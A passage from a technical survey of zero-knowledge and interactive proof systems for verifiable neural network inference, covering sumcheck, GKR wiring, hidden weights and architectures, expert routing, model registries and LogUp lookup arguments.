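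The prover works backwards through the network, but it has to compute the network forwards before it can prove anything. For a large language model, storing every intermediate value until the proof reaches it would take too much memory. In Solberg's *Sable*, the prover goes through the model twice and recomputes the values it didn't keep, so it never holds the witness of more than one layer at a time.

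### SafetyNets

In *SafetyNets*, Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017) presented what they believed was the first system for verifying deep neural network inference on an untrusted server. It combines Thaler's product sumcheck with a similar protocol for the activation function. The protocol doesn't hide the weights, which client and server both know, and because it is interactive, it doesn't produce a proof that a third party could check later.

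The client sends a batch of b inputs, so every layer multiplies a weight matrix W by a matrix Y with b columns. The server returns Z, the input to the final softmax, which the client applies itself because softmax isn't a polynomial. To check Z, the client picks a random point and evaluates the extension of Z there. A product sumcheck turns this value into a claim about W, which the client checks directly, and a claim about Y, the output of the previous activation function.

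All hidden layers use squaring as their activation function, because a sumcheck can handle polynomials but not ReLU. It isn't enough to square the claimed value, though. The table (2, 3) has the extension 2 + X, which is 6 at X = 4. The squares (4, 9) have the extension 4 + 5X, which is 24 at X = 4, not 36. The correct relation goes back to the table entries:

Ỹ(s, r) = Σ eq(s, j) · eq(r, k) · Z̃(j, k)²,

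where Z now stands for the values before squaring, j runs over the neurons and k over the inputs in the batch. Another sumcheck reduces this to one claim about Z, and the client moves on to the next product. Biases need one more short sumcheck per layer. Convolutions count as products with a mostly empty weight matrix. For pooling, which shrinks an image between layers, SafetyNets adds up neighbouring values instead of taking their maximum, so that this step can be merged into the next weight matrix.

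Ghodsi and colleagues tested two networks on three tasks. One has two convolutional layers with 5 × 5 kernels and a fully connected output layer. The other has about 12 million weights and three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons each.

| Task | Network | Prime | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Convolutional | 2¹²⁷ − 1 | 0.63% |
| Digits on random backgrounds | Convolutional | 2⁶¹ − 1 | 4.67% |
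| Speech sounds (TIMIT) | Fully connected | 2¹²⁷ − 1 | about 25% |

The networks with squaring were about as accurate as the same networks with ReLU, although training them required limiting the size of the gradients. Better results existed at the time, such as an error of 18.5% on TIMIT from an ensemble of nine networks. SafetyNets could probably have supported such an ensemble by verifying each network separately and letting the client average the outputs.

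For the speech network, proving added 5% to the server's running time. Client and server exchanged less than 8 kilobytes for a batch of 2,048 inputs, not counting the inputs and outputs, and the soundness error was below 2⁻³⁰. Verification was 8 to 82 times faster than running the network locally. This speedup depends on batching, because the client has to read every weight to check the claims about W, and it does this once per batch instead of once per input. With a single input, verifying would take about as much work as running the network.

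Squaring causes a more serious problem by making values grow rapidly from layer to layer. SafetyNets multiplies the trained weights and inputs by a scaling factor and rounds them to integers. Each activation then squares the accumulated scale. On digits with random backgrounds, a factor of 16 for both weights and inputs produced values up to 1.3 × 10¹⁵. A factor of 64 produced values up to 5.6 × 10²¹, far above the smaller field's limit of about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. A network with 16 layers and a factor of 16 would need numbers with more than 100,000 digits. Deeper networks therefore have to scale their values back down between layers. That requires rounding, which, like ReLU, a sumcheck can't handle directly.

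### Convolutions

If a convolution is written as a weight matrix of the kind SafetyNets uses, the matrix is huge and mostly zeros, and every row repeats the kernel's few weights. *zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) avoids this matrix by using Fourier transforms. To compute the convolution, the prover transforms the image and the kernel, multiplies the results entry by entry and transforms the product back. It then proves that it did each step correctly.

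A Fourier transform of N values is also a matrix product. The entry in row y and column x of its matrix is ω^(xy), where ω is a fixed element of the field whose powers repeat after N steps. Folding an arbitrary N × N matrix would take N² multiplications. For this one, folding the rows at a point u leaves a simple expression in column x:

Πᵢ (1 − uᵢ + uᵢ · ω^(2ⁱx)).

The last factor takes only two different values as x varies, the one before it takes four, and so on up to N. The prover can therefore build the folded row by starting with a list of two values and doubling its length at each step. Building the list takes about 2N multiplications. The fast Fourier transform takes on the order of N log N steps, so for large N the proof requires less work than the transform.

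zkCNN also covers ReLU and max pooling and keeps the weights secret. For VGG-16, the prover in *zkCNN* needed 88.3 seconds. The proof was 341 kilobytes long, and checking it took 59.3 milliseconds. These were remarkable figures for 2021. The often-quoted speedup of 1,264 over vCNN is less solid, because it compares a measured time with the estimate of 31 hours. On the much smaller LeNet-5, zkCNN was 213 times faster than ZEN.

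Balbás and colleagues point out that this approach makes the prover run several protocols for each convolution and pad the kernel to the size of the image. They return to matrix products, but make each patch of the image under the kernel a column of a new matrix. Multiplying the flattened kernel by this matrix gives the output, and a second sumcheck shows that the prover copied the patches correctly. The work grows with the size of the kernel, whereas in zkCNN it grows with the number of output channels, the separate filtered images that a layer produces. This helps a lot with a network like VGG-16, whose kernels have 9 entries per input channel and whose layers have 64 to 512 output channels. Even with a single channel, the proofs were 5 to 10 times shorter than zkCNN's, and for small kernels proving was faster by a similar factor.

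*VerfCNN, Optimal Complexity zkSNARK for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Qu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reduces the prover's work for a convolution with many channels to the combined size of its inputs and outputs. Proving VGG-16 inference takes 12.6 seconds, which is 6.7 times faster than zkCNN and about ten times as long as running the network on a CPU without a proof.

### Skipping zero weights

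Developers often prune networks, setting the least important weights to zero. A zero adds nothing when the prover folds the weight matrix, so the prover can skip it. Li, Liang and Dong use this in SpaGKR, the protocol they describe in *Sparsity-Aware Protocol for ZK-friendly ML Models*. The general version changes the wiring predicates of GKR so that only non-zero weights get a gate. A version for ordinary linear layers, SpaGKR-LS, needs one product sumcheck, and the prover's time is proportional to the number of non-zero weights. The SpaGKR-LS prover sends the same messages as it would without skipping, so the verifier need not know which weights are zero.

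Li and colleagues calculated the gains rather than measuring them. They counted field operations for a 512 × 1,024 weight matrix in which 90% of the entries are zero, and assumed that one multiplication takes as much work as ten additions. By this count, skipping the zeros reduces the work of proving by a factor of 9. If the remaining weights are all 1 or −1, folding them takes only additions and subtractions, and the factor rises to 45.

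Networks with weights limited to −1, 0 and 1 can be about as accurate as ordinary ones. But their design doesn't guarantee that 90% of the weights are zero. If only a third were zero, the same count would give a factor of about 14.

### One token at a time

A language model generates its reply one token at a time, and each step multiplies the weight matrices by a single vector. Folding a weight matrix takes one multiplication per weight, the same number as multiplying it by the vector. The product sumcheck therefore roughly doubles the number of multiplications, and Freivalds' check saves the client no work.

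If the proof can wait until the reply is complete, the prover can collect the vectors for all tokens into one matrix and prove a single product per weight matrix, as zkPyTorch does. But some clients want to check each token as it arrives.

To check that y = Mx for a fixed weight matrix M, such a client could draw a random vector r, compute rᵀM once in advance and store the result. For each later check, it only compares (rᵀM)x with rᵀy, which takes very few operations. An earlier system called Slalom did this. The client has to keep r secret, since a server that knows r can choose errors that cancel out, and reusing r gradually leaks information about it.

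Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, published in September 2026, found a way to prepare for these checks without any secret. Their client draws a new random vector e for each check, but one that is zero almost everywhere, so combining the few rows it selects is cheap. On its own, this would miss most errors. If one of 5,120 outputs is wrong and e has 75 non-zero entries, the check passes 98.5% of the time. The client therefore applies an error-correcting code, a fixed matrix G for which Gᵀ turns any non-zero error into a longer vector with many non-zero entries. The check becomes

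(eᵀQ)x = eᵀ(Gᵀy), with Q = GᵀM.

Q depends only on public data, so anyone can compute it once and publish it, and anyone else can verify it. If the code spreads every error over at least a fraction δ of the positions and e has t non-zero entries, a wrong y passes with probability at most

(1 − δ)ᵗ + 1/(|F| − 1).

The first term is the chance that e misses all the affected positions, and the second is the chance that it hits some but their contributions cancel. For example, with a 31-bit field, δ = 1/4 and t = 75, the bound is about 2⁻³⁰, and two independent checks bring it to about 2⁻⁶⁰. The bound holds even against a server with unlimited computing power.

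For a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix, the client's work took 7.27 milliseconds, compared with 135.12 milliseconds for multiplying locally. The client's time includes hiding x from the server, which the protocol can also do. On matrices up to 4,096 × 4,096, the protocol was up to 194.8 times faster than a sumcheck combined with a hash-based polynomial commitment.

In the complete system, the server multiplies by the weights, and the client computes everything else, including attention and activation functions. On a fast network connection, a laptop without a separate graphics processor generated 7 to 15 verified tokens per second from Llama 4, a model with 400 billion weights that it could not have run alone. With Qwen3-32B, the protocol was 81 to 270 times faster than local inference on the laptop and a desktop computer. The protocol's advantage looks unusually large here because the model didn't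 fit into either machine's memory, which made local inference extremely slow.

The server does almost no extra work, which no proof system can match. But the client has to take part in every step and ends up with nothing that would convince a third party. The weights must also be public, and Merbaum and colleagues identify the amount of preprocessed data the client has to store as a key bottleneck.

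### Proving the product and committing to its inputs

At the end of a product sumcheck, the verifier needs one value from the extension of each input matrix. In SafetyNets, the client has the weights and computes the value for the weight matrix itself. When the weights are secret or too large for the verifier to read, the prover has to commit to them and prove that the value is correct, which can take much more work than the sumcheck.

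By a rough estimate, the prover's extra work for the product in the example layer would take about 0.7 seconds at the speed Thaler measured in 2013. Committing to the layer's 26 million weights would take about 45 seconds at the speed Xia and colleagues give for a hash-based commitment. That is around 60 times as long, and the difference between the machines is unlikely to account for all of it.

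The prover can commit to the weights once and use the commitment for many proofs, although it still has to prove a new value each time. It can't reuse commitments to values that depend on the prompt. A network like those in SafetyNets needs no commitments to such values, because every hidden layer is a polynomial in the one before it, so a claim about one layer can be reduced to a claim about the previous layer. This doesn't work directly for ReLU, softmax and rounding, so the prover supplies additional values, such as binary digits or positions in a lookup table, and usually has to commit to them.

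In *Sable*, these additional values make up most of what the prover commits to. For the 16,384-token sequence mentioned earlier, the product sumcheck avoids a separate equation for each of about 5 × 10¹⁴ multiplications by weights, but the prover still commits to almost 20 times as many values as there are weights.

This also explains why reported overheads often can't be compared directly. SafetyNets adds only 5% to the server's time because its weights are public and its activation function is squaring. VerfCNN multiplies the time by ten, but it hides the weights and proves a standard network. The operation counts for SpaGKR cover the sumcheck alone, so a prover that also has to commit to its data would gain less than a factor of 9 or 45.

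## Which parts of the computation the verifier must see

In a sumcheck for a matrix product, the verifier knows the operation and the sizes of the matrices. With an arbitrary circuit, learning how the gates connect can take the verifier as much work as running the network. In GKR, all of this work consists of evaluating two functions, the wiring predicates, which also determine how much of a network a provider can keep secret.

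### The layer equation

GKR works on a circuit arranged in layers. Layer 0 holds the outputs, the last layer holds the inputs, and every gate in layer i adds or multiplies two values from layer i + 1. In the notation of Thaler, addᵢ(z, a, b) is 1 if gate z adds the values at positions a and b, and 0 otherwise. The predicate multᵢ does the same for multiplication. Let Addᵢ and Multᵢ be their multilinear extensions, and Ṽᵢ the extension of the values in layer i. Then

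Ṽᵢ(z) = Σ [Addᵢ(z, a, b) · (Ṽᵢ₊₁(a) + Ṽᵢ₊₁(b)) + Multᵢ(z, a, b) · Ṽᵢ₊₁(a) · Ṽᵢ₊₁(b)],

where a and b run over all positions in layer i + 1. If z is a 0/1 point, only the term for gate z remains. The equation then holds at every other point too, by the same argument as for the matrix product.

Take a layer with two gates over the inputs 5, 4, 3 and 7. Gate 0 adds the first two inputs and gate 1 multiplies the last two, so the outputs are 9 and 21. At z = 3 the extension of the outputs is −2·9 + 3·21 = 45. A sumcheck over the four bits of a and b reduces this claim to a random point, say a = (2, 5) and b = (4, 3). The prover states that the extension of the inputs is 46 at a and 54 at b. The verifier computes the wiring values modulo 97:

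Add₀ = (1 − z)(1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − b₁)b₂ = 72,

Mult₀ = z · a₁(1 − a₂) · b₁b₂ = −288 = 3.

The verifier then checks that the last sumcheck polynomial, evaluated at the last random challenge, equals 72·(46 + 54) + 3·46·54, which is 5 modulo 97. In a deeper circuit, it merges the claims about 46 and 54 into one, as described earlier, and runs another sumcheck for the next layer.

Apart from the random challenges, 72 and 3 are the only numbers in this check that don't come from the prover. If the prover could choose them too, it could make any claim pass.

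Neural networks don't fit the strict layering. A residual connection skips layers, and a weight used in the thirtieth layer is an input to the whole circuit, so a strictly layered circuit would have to copy these values through every layer in between. *zkComposer* (2026) avoids the copies by adding predicates for wires that come from more distant layers.

### Regular and irregular wiring

In the example, each gate contributed one product to the wiring values. If a layer has a million gates connected at random, the verifier has to add up a million products, which is about as much work as evaluating the layer directly. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) uses circuits of this kind to test language-model agents as provers. A public table lists the two input positions of every gate, and the verifier evaluates the wiring from that table.

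Now suppose that gate z always multiplies its two neighbours, the values at positions 2z and 2z + 1. Write a as a′ followed by its last bit a₀, and b likewise. The predicate then has the extension

Mult(z, a, b) = (1 − a₀) · b₀ · Πⱼ (zⱼa′ⱼb′ⱼ + (1 − zⱼ)(1 − a′ⱼ)(1 − b′ⱼ)).

For 2²⁰ gates, about a million, the product has 20 factors, and the verifier needs around a hundred multiplications.

The original theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues assumes this kind of regularity. The circuit must be uniform, meaning that a program with memory proportional to log S can generate a circuit of size S. For depth d and an input of length n, the verifier then runs in time n · poly(d, log S), and the prover and verifier exchange d · polylog(S) bits. Even then, the verifier doesn't evaluate the wiring polynomial itself, because the prover supplies the value and proves it with a further protocol. *The GKR Protocol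 Revisited* (Kaltofen, 2022) studies the more general case in which the program that describes the wiring may take polynomial time.

For a neural network, a designer can usually write the formulas by hand. The ordinary circuit for a matrix product has one gate for every triple (i, j, k) that multiplies entry (i, k) of one matrix by entry (k, j) of the other. Its predicate only tests whether index bits are equal. The product sumcheck builds these tests into its equation, so the verifier needs only the dimensions. Benno and colleagues criticise DeepProve, a GKR-based system, for running the general protocol on matrix products, which slows the prover by at least a constant factor.

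An attention layer divides its columns among several heads, which work separately, and then joins their results. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the division and the joining as fixed wiring. Its smaller model has 512 columns in 8 heads of 64, so three of the nine column bits give the head and six give the position within it. The verifier selects a head by setting the variables for those three bits to constants.

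The causal mask, which stops a token from attending to later ones, also has a short formula. Let c be the position attended to and r the position of the current token. Starting from L₀ = 1 and going from the lowest bit to the highest,

Lⱼ = (1 − cⱼ)rⱼ + (cⱼrⱼ + (1 − cⱼ)(1 − rⱼ)) · Lⱼ₋₁.

The last value is 1 if c ≤ r and 0 otherwise. For 16,384 tokens, this takes 14 steps, while the mask has 268 million entries. Solberg uses such formulas for position numbers, masks and the choice of a token from the vocabulary.

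A transformer also repeats the same layer many times with different weights, so one set of formulas covers every layer. *Sable* uses this repetition to speed up proving by recording the GPU operations for one middle layer and replaying them for most of the others. This shortened a proof for 64 layers and 4,096 tokens from 133 to 106 seconds.

Some public data has no short formula, such as *Sable*'s lookup table, which has 67 million rows and includes rounded values of the exponential function. In preprocessing, someone goes through the table once and publishes a commitment to it. In every later proof, the prover opens that commitment at the random point. On a small test model, this reduced the number of elements the verifier had to process from 4.7 billion to about 30,000.

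Irregular wiring can be preprocessed in the same way, and Groth16 and halo2 do this for an entire constraint system when they generate their verifying keys. Preprocessing takes at least as long as reading the whole circuit, so it is worthwhile only if many proofs share that circuit. The client also has to recompute the commitment or trust the party that computed it.

### Hiding the input, the weights, the architecture and the size

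Benno and colleagues write that zero-knowledge proofs can potentially hide a model's inputs, its weights and even its architecture. How hard each is to hide depends on what the verifier needs it for.

**Input.** A proof can hide an input from the verifier but not from the prover, who runs the network on it. A client who wants to hide a prompt from the server needs a different technique, such as the one Merbaum and colleagues use. Providers may want to hide a system prompt or the model's reasoning from the client, but *Sable* doesn't allow this. Its verifier uses the tokens to work out which rows of the embedding table enter the network, so the client must receive the full sequence, including anything the server puts before the prompt. For the same reason, a proof that covers several clients' requests would reveal each client's prompt to the others.

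*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) makes hidden prompts and hidden reasoning part of the witness. The provider commits to the hidden prompts in advance, so it can't quietly change them for one customer. The client still learns the number of reasoning tokens, which the interface already reports. Because the prompts and reasoning are hidden, the system has to prove steps that *Sable*'s verifier can do in the open, such as assembling the full prompt from its parts.

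Weights are inputs to the circuit, so hiding them doesn't affect the wiring. Under the theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues, a verifier that can obtain the extension of the input at one point, instead of reading the whole input, runs in time poly(d, log S), without the factor n. A polynomial commitment provides that value. zkCNN and ZKML both hide the weights in this way.

Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype for proving inference, in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the client downloads a 6.5-megabyte commitment for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. The provider needs about 39 minutes to prepare the commitment, which lasts for roughly 16 million requests. Infobae reports that the provider then has to repeat the preparation. Anthropic warns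 that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights.

The designer partly decides how much information about the weights goes into the circuit's wiring. Bionetta's circuit contains the weights, so anyone who generates its keys has to know them. In the general version of SpaGKR, if the verifier evaluates the wiring predicates itself, it learns which weights the developer pruned, because only the remaining weights have gates.

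**Architecture.** FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture. This is normal, because the verifier's formulas describe the network. A designer can hide the architecture with a universal circuit, which takes a description of another circuit as input and evaluates that circuit. The description becomes part of the witness, and the verifier needs to know only the universal circuit. The universal circuit is larger than the circuits it evaluates because it must be able to send any value to any gate. A zkVM works on the same principle, with a program in place of the circuit description, and this adds the extra work per instruction described earlier.

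Using a committed list of operations takes less computation. Jolt Atlas checks each executed step against a committed ONNX graph. If the commitment is hiding and the rest of the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier could in principle check the proof without learning the graph. Cong and colleagues designed their matrix constraint system to hide the architecture too.

Song aims to hide a model's depth, width, form of attention, expert structure and number formats. Opening this information inside the proof takes about 400,000 cells, which is almost nothing compared with the 1.47 billion cells for a proof about a model with 0.6 billion weights. But the current version still publicly fixes the coarse dimensions of models without experts, and Song leaves to future work the problem of hiding which of several architectures a model uses.

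Even when the architecture is hidden, the length of the proof reveals information about the model's size. GKR runs one sumcheck per layer and one round per variable, so the number of messages reveals the depth and approximate width. Jolt Atlas pads its trace to the next power of two, so the proof reveals the number of steps only to within a factor of two.

Hiding more than that takes more padding. Song's verifier sees a public profile of upper limits, and the proof's size and arrival time must not depend on the real values. A provider with a 64-layer model and a public limit of 80 layers would do 25% more work if it proved all 80 layers. Song's prover checks only a random sample of the computation, so a generous limit should add less work.

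### Structure that depends on the data

A circuit has fixed wires, but in some networks the input determines which weights are used. In each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, a small router scores 128 blocks called experts, and each token goes to the eight with the highest scores. A circuit could compute all 128 experts and multiply the unselected results by zero, but this takes 16 times as much work as computing only the selected eight.

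Solberg instead has the prover commit to the choice of experts and justify it. For every token, the prover names a threshold expert and gives each expert a selection bit. The constraints force the bit to be 1 if and only if the expert's score is above the threshold expert's score, or the two scores are equal and the expert's index is no larger than the threshold expert's. The bits must add up to eight.

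An example with four experts shows why the prover has no freedom here. The experts are numbered 0 to 3 and have scores 7, 9, 7 and 2, and the model should use two of them. The correct choice is experts 0 and 1, because ties go to the smaller index. With expert 0 as the threshold, the constraints select exactly these two. If the prover names expert 2 as the threshold in order to use it, experts 0, 1 and 2 all qualify and the sum is three rather than two. Naming expert 1 selects one expert, and naming expert 3 selects all four.

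The matrix product then has to use the weights of the chosen expert. If eₛ is the expert in a token's slot s, its weight matrix is

W(slot s) = Σₑ [e = eₛ] · Wₑ,

where the bracket is 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the others. One sumcheck reduces a claim about the slot's output to a claim about the slot's weights. Another, over the expert index, reduces that to a claim about the committed weights of all experts stacked together. The verifier uses the same formulas whatever the router chose.

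Proving time falls much less than the number of active weights does. *Sable* proves 4,096 tokens of this model in 84.7 seconds, compared with 121.8 for the dense Qwen3-32B, although each token uses only about a tenth as many weights. Attention and table lookups remain, and every proof must still open the commitment to all the weights, which probably accounts for much of the difference. FlashProve relies more heavily on routing. According to Help Net Security, its prover computes with only about 17 billion of the 400 billion weights per token. It doesn't support models without experts.

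**Sequence length.** A longer prompt needs a larger circuit, so a system for prompts of any length has to describe a family of circuits. The formulas above do this, since only the number of variables changes. In attention, *Sable* divides the table of scores into 128 × 128 tiles and keeps those on or below the diagonal. For 4,096 tokens, that is 528 of 1,024 tiles, and the verifier can derive the list from the length alone. In preprocessing, however, *Sable* needs separate commitments to the weights and fixed tables for each shape, so a provider would have to publish a set for every length it supports.

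Dimensions that aren't powers of two must be padded. If the inner dimension of a matrix product is 3 and the table has room for 4, any non-zero values in the unused column of the first matrix and the unused row of the second would add a false term to every entry of the result. Liang and colleagues therefore fix the padding to zero in the registered model, and their verifier rejects tables with non-zero padding. Padding can also waste a lot of space. Rounding up *Sable*'s model width of 5,120 to a power of two gives 8,192, which is 60% more. Solberg avoids this by committing to the weights in blocks of 1,024 × 1,024.

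Generating a reply token by token suits GKR poorly, because each token depends on the one before it. Translating 16 generated tokens through 64 layers directly would stack 16 copies of the network, for a total of 1,024 layers. *Sable* avoids this as zkPyTorch does, by running the finished text through the 64 layers in a single pass. The causal mask allows this because it keeps every position independent of later text. A prompt of 100 tokens and a reply of 16 need 115 positions, since the last token is not an input to the network.

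This pass gives the same guarantee as checking the reply token by token. The prediction after the prompt depends only on the prompt, so if it matches the first token of the reply, that token is correct. The next prediction depends only on the prompt and that token, and so on to the end. For this to work, the network must compute exactly the same values in one pass as it did one token at a time, which integer arithmetic ensures, and the proof must compare every prediction with the text. *Sable* does this comparison for the whole reply. Solberg notes that a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the one most likely to follow a window of text.

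### What both sides have to agree on

The verifier's formulas contain many constants, and whoever sets them determines what the proof establishes. For example, a transformer applies the activation function SiLU in every layer, and *Sable* looks up its values in a table. If the server could choose this table, it could fill it with zeros, which would disable a large part of the network, and still produce a valid proof.

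*Sable* therefore relies on a registry, which publishes the weight commitment C_W and a hash, h_circ, with the model. The hash covers everything else: the model's configuration, shapes, biases, scaling constants and table contents. Solberg insists that neither value may come from the server. For an open model, anyone can recompute both from the published weights and the conversion program, so the client doesn't have to trust the registry. The conversion program takes less than four minutes on one GPU for the 32-billion-weight model.

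This check can fail even if no one has substituted the weights, because the conversion uses floating-point arithmetic and Solberg acknowledges that other hardware may round a few weights differently. A single different weight gives a different hash, so an auditor whose result doesn't match would have to compare the weights themselves to tell a rounding difference from a substitution.

Even simple rules such as rounding need an exact definition. *Sable* rounds halves up, so −2.5 becomes −2, while Liang and colleagues round halves away from zero, which gives −3. They also keep the original program's order of operations, because reordering them would change the intermediate rounding. Two honest parties using different conventions would eventually get different replies, and the verifier would reject an honest proof.

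The tokenizer, the program that splits text into numbered tokens, matters for the same reason. *Sable*'s statement is about token numbers, so the client has to split the text itself. The tokenizer for Qwen2.5-32B has 151,665 tokens, but the model's output matrix has 152,064 rows. Solberg includes the extra rows when picking the most likely token, so a verifier that left them out would check a slightly different function.

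In the system by Liang and colleagues, the publisher submits the architecture and weights to a trusted registrar. The registrar checks the structure and the size of the numbers, commits to each weight table and signs a model identifier, which also covers the rules for padding and rounding. Each request gets its own identifier, which fixes the input, the number of tokens and a fresh random number. The protocol does not keep the model or the input confidential, and a dishonest registrar could register the wrong model.

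The agreement also covers only part of the model. The registered part is a version of the transformer with only polynomial operations. Separate small networks supply the values that polynomials can't produce, such as the scaling factors for normalisation, and the proof uses these values without checking how they were computed. The proof also excludes the embedding, the final output layer and the choice of the next token.

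Verifying one block of a 32-million-weight model on eight tokens took 0.207 seconds, 2.29 times as long as running the block again. The verifier doesn't need the weights, but it receives 126 megabytes of public parameters, about the size of the whole model's weights at four bytes each. The experiment shows that registration and proof can work together, but at this size the client would be better off running the model.

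With a closed model, nobody outside the company can recompute the commitment to the weights. *Sable*'s soundness theorem assumes that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127, and the client would have to rely on the company it distrusts to guarantee this. Solberg suggests proving the range of the weights once for each release, but hasn't built such a proof.

The client also needs a verifier program that implements the agreed description correctly. FlashProve comes with two, a fast one in C++ and a slow reference version in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The two agreed on every test proof, but the developers don't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them by hand.

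## Activations, softmax and lookup arguments

Sumcheck suits a matrix product because each entry is a sum of products, which is a polynomial of degree two. The steps between matrix products, such as activations and softmax, are harder to prove. They take little of the computing time in ordinary inference, but the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists them as one of two recurring main sources of work in proving, along with fitting real numbers into a finite field.

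### Why these functions are awkward

Every function on a finite field is a polynomial, but its degree can be very large. If the elements modulo 97 represent the integers −48 to 48, ReLU is zero at 49 of them, so any polynomial that matches it has at least 49 roots and a degree of at least 49. With *Sable*'s prime, the degree would exceed a billion, and the prover would have to send more than a billion coefficients in a sumcheck round. Even a polynomial that is correct only for 16-bit inputs has a degree of at least 32,769.

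GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, is a smooth relative of ReLU. It multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Softmax turns a row of scores z₁, …, zₙ into positive weights that add up to one:

softmax(z)ⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ).

Normalisation typically subtracts the mean from a vector and divides the result by the standard deviation. Between them, softmax and normalisation need exponentials, square roots and ordinary division. A finite field has its own division, but the results don't approximate ordinary quotients. For example, 1/3 modulo 97 is 65 rather than about 0.33, because 3 · 65 = 195 ≡ 1 (mod 97).

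### Polynomials, digits or tables

One remedy is to replace the activation function, as SafetyNets did with squaring, but the developer then has to train the network with the new function. Approximating the original function avoids this. zkGPT, by Qu and colleagues, approximates GELU as ReLU minus a correction, which is |x| times a quadratic polynomial in |x|. A bit switches the correction on or off depending on whether |x| reaches a threshold. Neither |x| nor the bit is a low-degree polynomial in x, so proving even this approximation requires another method as well.

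Splitting a number into binary digits gives an exact ReLU, but it takes b + 2 equations for a b-bit number, and the prover has to commit to every digit. More complicated functions take far more equations. Qu and colleagues cite an earlier system that emulated floating-point circuits and needed thousands of relations for a single division or exponentiation.

The third remedy is a lookup argument, which shows that every input-output pair the prover used appears in a public table. This works for any function whose table is of manageable size. In 2024, *Scalable Zero-knowledge Proofs for Non-linear Functions in Machine Learning* split long inputs into digits so that small tables suffice. According to Peng and colleagues, this reduced the running time by a factor of about 100 for ReLU, 179 for softmax and 77 to 86 for GELU.

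Division and square roots don't need a table of results. The prover supplies the answer as advice, a value that it computes outside the proof and then justifies. To show that 17/5 rounds to 3, it proves

5 · (2·3 − 1) ≤ 2 · 17 < 5 · (2·3 + 1),

or 25 ≤ 34 < 35. The answer 4 would need 35 ≤ 34. Likewise, y is the rounded square root of x if (2y − 1)² ≤ 4x < (2y + 1)². For x = 30 and y = 5 this is 81 ≤ 120 < 121. An inequality is itself a lookup, since the difference of its two sides must appear in a table of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on up to some limit. A negative difference becomes a very large field element, which isn't in the table.

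Using advice greatly reduces proving time. Qu and colleagues use it to prove all the normalisation layers of GPT-2 in under 30 seconds, while the 2024 system, which they say proves numerical iterations instead, needs more than 4,000 seconds. *zkComposer* describes advice combined with lookups as the typical treatment of activations.

### LogUp

Most of the work now consists of showing that a long list of values appears in a table. The simplest modern argument for this is LogUp, which Haböck (2023), in *Multivariate lookups based on logarithmic derivatives*, derives from an identity between two products. Let the lookups be a₁, …, a_N and the table entries t₁, …, t_M. If every lookup is in the table, and tⱼ occurs mⱼ times among the lookups, then

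Πᵢ (X − aᵢ) = Πⱼ (X − tⱼ)^mⱼ.

The exponents make this expensive to prove, because the prover would have to compute powers with exponents that the verifier doesn't know. Taking the logarithm of both sides turns the products into sums and the exponents into factors. Differentiating then removes the logarithms, since the derivative of log(X − a) is 1/(X − a):

Σᵢ 1/(X − aᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ/(X − tⱼ).

Finite fields have no such logarithms, but Haböck uses the ordinary rules for differentiating polynomials to show that the final equation still holds in them.

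For the lookups 2, 2, 5 in the table 1, 2, 5, the multiplicities are 0, 2 and 1, and the equation is

1/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 5) = 0/(X − 1) + 2/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 5).

The prover commits to the lookups and the multiplicities. The verifier then picks a random X, say 10. Both sides equal 1/4 + 1/5 = 9/20, which is 15 modulo 97.

Suppose the prover looks up 3 instead of 5. The left side then contains 1/(X − 3), which over the real numbers grows without limit near X = 3, while no term on the right does. Over the field, multiplying the difference between the two sides by all the denominators gives a non-zero polynomial of degree at most three, so the two sides agree for at most three values of X, whatever multiplicities the prover commits to. With the multiplicities 0, 2 and 1, for example, the left side at X = 10 is 87 and the right side is still 15.

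An activation table holds pairs (x, y), so the verifier draws another random number β, and both parties replace each pair with the single number x + βy. Two different pairs give the same number for at most one β.

Plookup, the usual method before LogUp, has the prover commit to a sorted list of all lookups and table entries together. In LogUp, the prover instead commits only to the multiplicities (how many times each table entry is looked up) and some helper values. Haböck estimates from operation counts that LogUp is about 1.5 times as fast for one column of lookups and about four times as fast for 20 columns that share a table.

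### More lookups than the field allows

Modulo 97, adding up 97 copies of anything gives zero. If the prover looks up the false value 3 exactly 97 times, the left side gains 97/(X − 3) = 0, so all 97 false lookups pass. Haböck's theorem therefore requires fewer lookups than the field's characteristic, the smallest number of ones that add up to zero. For the integers modulo p, the characteristic is p.

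With a 256-bit prime, nobody will ever reach this limit. But *Sable*'s prime is about 2.1 × 10⁹, and according to Solberg a sequence of 16,384 tokens needs about 7 × 10¹¹ lookups, roughly 330 times the prime. Drawing the challenges from a larger extension field doesn't raise the limit, because the extension has the same characteristic.

Solberg splits the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰, each with its own multiplicities. In the small example, a limit of 96 lookups per group would split the 97 false ones, perhaps into 96 and 1. The first group would then contain the term 96/(X − 3), which isn't zero, so the check would almost certainly fail in a large field. The long sequence needs about 650 groups, and *Sable*'s table has 2²⁶ rows. If every group has a multiplicity for every row, the multiplicities total about 4.4 × 10¹⁰ values, or roughly 7% of everything the prover commits to.

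Groups can also share one column of multiplicities. *Bypassing the characteristic bound in logUp* (Eagen and Haböck, 2024) does this by giving each group a different random weight. With weights 1 and α, the false value 3 gets the total 96 + α, which is zero modulo 97 only if α = 1. The prover must fix its lookups before it learns α, so it can't choose them to cancel. However, the multiplicities become random-looking field elements instead of small counts, and some commitment schemes handle such elements less efficiently.

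Logup* (Soukhanov, 2025) avoids the problem differently. This variant of logup is for small tables in which the prover looks up entries by position. The prover doesn't commit to any additional list of the same length as the list of positions, and the limit described here on the number of lookups doesn't apply.

### Adding the fractions with GKR

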